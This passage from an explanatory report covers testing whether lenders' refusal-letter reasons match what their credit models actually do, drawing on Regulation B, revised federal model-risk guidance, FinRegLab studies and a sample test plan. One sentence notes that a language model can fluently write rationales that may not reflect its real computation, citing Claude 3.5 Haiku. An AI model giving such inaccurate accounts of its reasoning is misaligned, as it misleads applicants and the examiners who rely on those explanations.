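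The 128 papers that tested with people varied in quality. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Some only asked participants a yes-or-no question about whether they found the method explainable, and others compared it with an obviously worse explanation, such as one with grammatical errors. Suh and colleagues checked only for tests with people, so a paper could count toward the 128 without any evidence that its explanations were accurate.

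### What a lender must tell a refused applicant

In US consumer lending, an inaccurate explanation can break the law. Regulation B requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal and to describe accurately the factors they considered. Under the official commentary of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), lenders do not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a letter may cite "amount of debt" without giving an acceptable amount. The CFPB sets no number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help.

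A letter that cites debt violates this rule if debt had no effect on the model's output. If debt had a small effect and ZIP code a large one, the lender considered debt, but it was perhaps not a principal reason for the refusal. The lender can tell the difference only by measuring both effects. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* notes that refusal letters also help people correct mistakes. An applicant who learns that her debts counted against her can check whether the lender had the right figure, but a false reason would lead her to check the wrong record.

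Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons for refusing credit. According to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, a lender does not comply by ticking the listed reason closest to the real one. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". An applicant given the broader reason might get a reference from a finance company, which this lender would disregard.

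In May 2022, the CFPB (2022) stated in Circular 2022-03 that a lender must give specific reasons even when it relies on complex algorithms. In Circular 2023-03, it addressed the use of sample forms with AI. The bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal removed the bureau's explanation of how the rule applies to complex models but left the rule in place. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, published a commentary on the "continued vitality" of the withdrawn documents.

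Amendments to Regulation B took effect in July 2026. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau then removed references to disparate impact from its instructions to examiners, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Updates ECOA Baseline Review Procedures* (2026). Disparate impact is liability for a neutral rule that disproportionately harms a protected group, regardless of intent. Examiners still review the risks of lenders' models, but they are now less likely to challenge a ZIP code rule merely because of its effect on a racial group. An accurate refusal letter is therefore more valuable, because it may be the only way an applicant learns that the rule exists.

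### Federal guidance on model risk

On April 17, 2026, bank supervisors also replaced their 2011 guidance on models, which Phillips and colleagues had cited in support of the Knowledge Limits principle. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) superseded it in a joint action with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and one other agency. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinded a 1997 bulletin on how to examine credit scoring models.

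The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* mentions interpretability once. When reviewing a model's theory is impractical, it suggests assessing whether the design is sound by using "interpretability measures", which it does not define, or by comparing the model with others. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They will not criticize a bank for departing from it, but they can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices.

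The agencies advise banks to validate products they buy, including the soundness of the design, even when the vendor withholds the code. This advice gives a lender little support for leaving its explanations untested because the vendor limited access.

The April guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents. On November 4, 2026, the OCC issued a separate framework for examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is the government's new term for AI. The framework covers credit decisions, but the OCC (2026) describes it as more applicable to generative and agentic systems and leaves other models to the April guidance. The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that examiners can score a system's explainability by whether someone can trace an output to a rationale sufficient for legal duties such as refusal notices. If tracing requires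 only a written rationale for each refusal, a language model can write that rationale as fluently as Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the one.

### Explanation tools on credit models

FinRegLab, a nonprofit research center, worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford to test commercial explanation tools on credit models. It published the findings in April 2022 and an update, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, in July 2023. The team built a range of underwriting models and applied tools from seven companies (Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI) and several open-source tools. FinRegLab then analyzed the results, partly by comparing the tools' outputs for the same questions about the same models.

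The comparison holds the model constant, so any difference between two answers must come from the tools or their settings. Such differences matter to a lender choosing a vendor, because the choice could change the reasons in its refusal letters. But as with the conflicting explanations Krishna and colleagues studied, neither agreement nor disagreement between the tools shows which are right.

FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* concluded that tools for managing explainability and fairness "hold promise" and that regulatory guidance could encourage more consistent use. That conclusion is reasonable for tools in general, but it gives a lender little assurance about its own letters. The team's short paper *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* reported more specifically that automated tools that search for less discriminatory versions of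 a model improved fairness metrics. Success is easier to establish for fairness than for explanations, because anyone with the decisions and the applicants' groups can calculate a fairness metric, whereas nobody has a comparable record of a model's true reasons.

A model built for a study differs from one that a bank has retrained for years on its own data and runs within a vendor's software, so lenders have to test the systems they use.

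### A test plan for one lender

The plan below is an example, not a NIST requirement. It is for a lender that uses an opaque model with 20 features to decide on personal loans and sends refused applicants a letter with up to four reasons. The lender picks the reasons by comparing the applicant's value for each feature with the typical value among applicants just above the passing score, one of the methods in the official interpretation of Regulation B. The thresholds are also examples, and the lender should write down its own before it sees any results.

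| Principle | Evidence collected | Test | Result that counts as failure | What stays unverified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Refusal letters and the logs behind them | Check 300 random refusals for a specific reason and a matching log entry | Any refusal that lacks either | Up to about 1% of refusals could still lack one |
| Meaningful | Predictions by 200 people whose numeracy is similar to applicants'; half see the letters | Ask them to predict decisions on altered applications in which debt and ZIP code vary independently | People with letters are not significantly more accurate | Whether a low score means the letters are unclear or false; how other readers would do |
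| Explanation accuracy | 1,000 refused applications, with scores | Replace one feature at a time with its typical value and run the model again | An unlisted feature raises the score more than a listed one in over 5% of cases, or a feature that letters cite never changes any score | Effects of features in combination; groups of weak signals that stand in for race |
| Knowledge limits | 200 out-of-scope applications, such as business loans or incomes in the wrong currency, and 1,000 ordinary ones | Count how many the system refers to a person | It refers under 95% of the out-of-scope applications or over 5% of the ordinary ones | Kinds of application nobody thought to include |

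The figure of 1% in the top row comes from a short calculation. If 1% of all refusals lacked an explanation, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 300 would be:

*0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05*

A clean sample therefore makes a rate much above 1% unlikely. The test of meaningfulness is less precise. If each person makes ten predictions and about 60% are right, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups is at least 4 percentage points, so letters that help people only slightly could fail the test.

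The accuracy test takes 20,000 extra runs of the model, which a computer can usually finish quickly. It compares scores rather than decisions because an applicant with two serious problems might still be refused after fixing one. It also allows for features that have no effect on a particular applicant, such as the second guarantor in the earlier example.

The lender whose model decides by ZIP code would pass the top row, because every refused applicant gets a letter citing debt. It would fail the accuracy test in all 1,000 cases, because changing an applicant's debt would not affect the score, but changing the ZIP code would raise it.

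The test must match the claim in the letter. If the lender instead chose its reasons by Shapley value, some correct letters could fail this test, and the lender would need a test that measures average contributions. Staff who did not build the model should run the plan and repeat it after each retraining, as NIST suggests under Measure 2.9 for changes in a model over time. Testing these staff on retrained copies of the model with planted reasons would show whether they could detect a combination of weak signals.

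### Using a simple model instead

A lender could avoid much of this work by using a self-interpretable model, such as a short decision tree or a points system. Such models don't always make worse decisions than complex ones, though that is the usual objection to them. In Rudin's 2018 paper, a list of three rules based on age, sex and past offenses predicted rearrest in Broward County, Florida, about as well as COMPAS. But rearrest is difficult to predict by any method, so a complex model had little room to do better. A complex model's advantage could be larger for a lender with detailed records of each applicant's spending.

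The lender can measure the cost on its own data by training both kinds of model on the same records and comparing them on later loans. If *b* is the number of loans that only the opaque model predicts correctly, *c* is the number that only the simple one does, and *n* is the total, then:

*difference in accuracy = (b − c) / n*

*95% margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(b + c) / n*

Suppose that of 10,000 later loans, both models are right about 8,200, only the opaque model is right about 400, and only the simple one is right about 320. The opaque model is then right 86.0% of the time and the simple one 85.2%, a difference of 0.8 points, give or take about 0.5. Managers can convert that difference into money and compare it with the cost of running the accuracy test after every retraining and the legal risk of false letters.

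The lender has repayment outcomes only for loans it made, so this estimate cannot account for applicants whom only the simple model would approve. The result also shows only that this one simple model did worse. To meet Rudin's standard, the lender would need to try several simple models before keeping the opaque one.

A simple model makes it much easier to establish that an explanation is accurate, but an engineer still has to confirm that the letters describe the version of the model in use. She also has to choose a baseline, which can change the main reason for a refusal even when the model is a plain weighted sum.

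A simple model's inputs need checking too, because they may come from opaque models. The company that analyzes drivers' faces trained separate neural networks to detect signs such as closed eyes and yawns, then fitted a simple model to their outputs to judge drowsiness. The simple model shows that closed eyes affected the result, but not why a network classified the eyes as closed. A points system that includes a vendor's opaque credit score has the same weakness.

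Models that are explainable by design need as much testing for meaningfulness as other models. Some papers in the review by Suh and colleagues skipped human tests because they considered their models explainable by design, but the review also cites evidence that experts can greatly overestimate their understanding of methods they helped create. In the house-price experiments, showing people all of a two-feature model made them worse at correcting an obvious error. Simple models also don't automatically detect inputs outside their limits. A decision tree that receives an income in yen instead of dollars will approve the applicant unless someone adds a rule to stop it.

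The strongest reason to prefer a simple model is that a bad rule is harder to hide in one. If the model refuses people by ZIP code, an auditor can read the rule and object to it without running 20,000 tests. She may still miss a rule about length of residence that has a similar effect, because reading a rule does not show whom it excludes.
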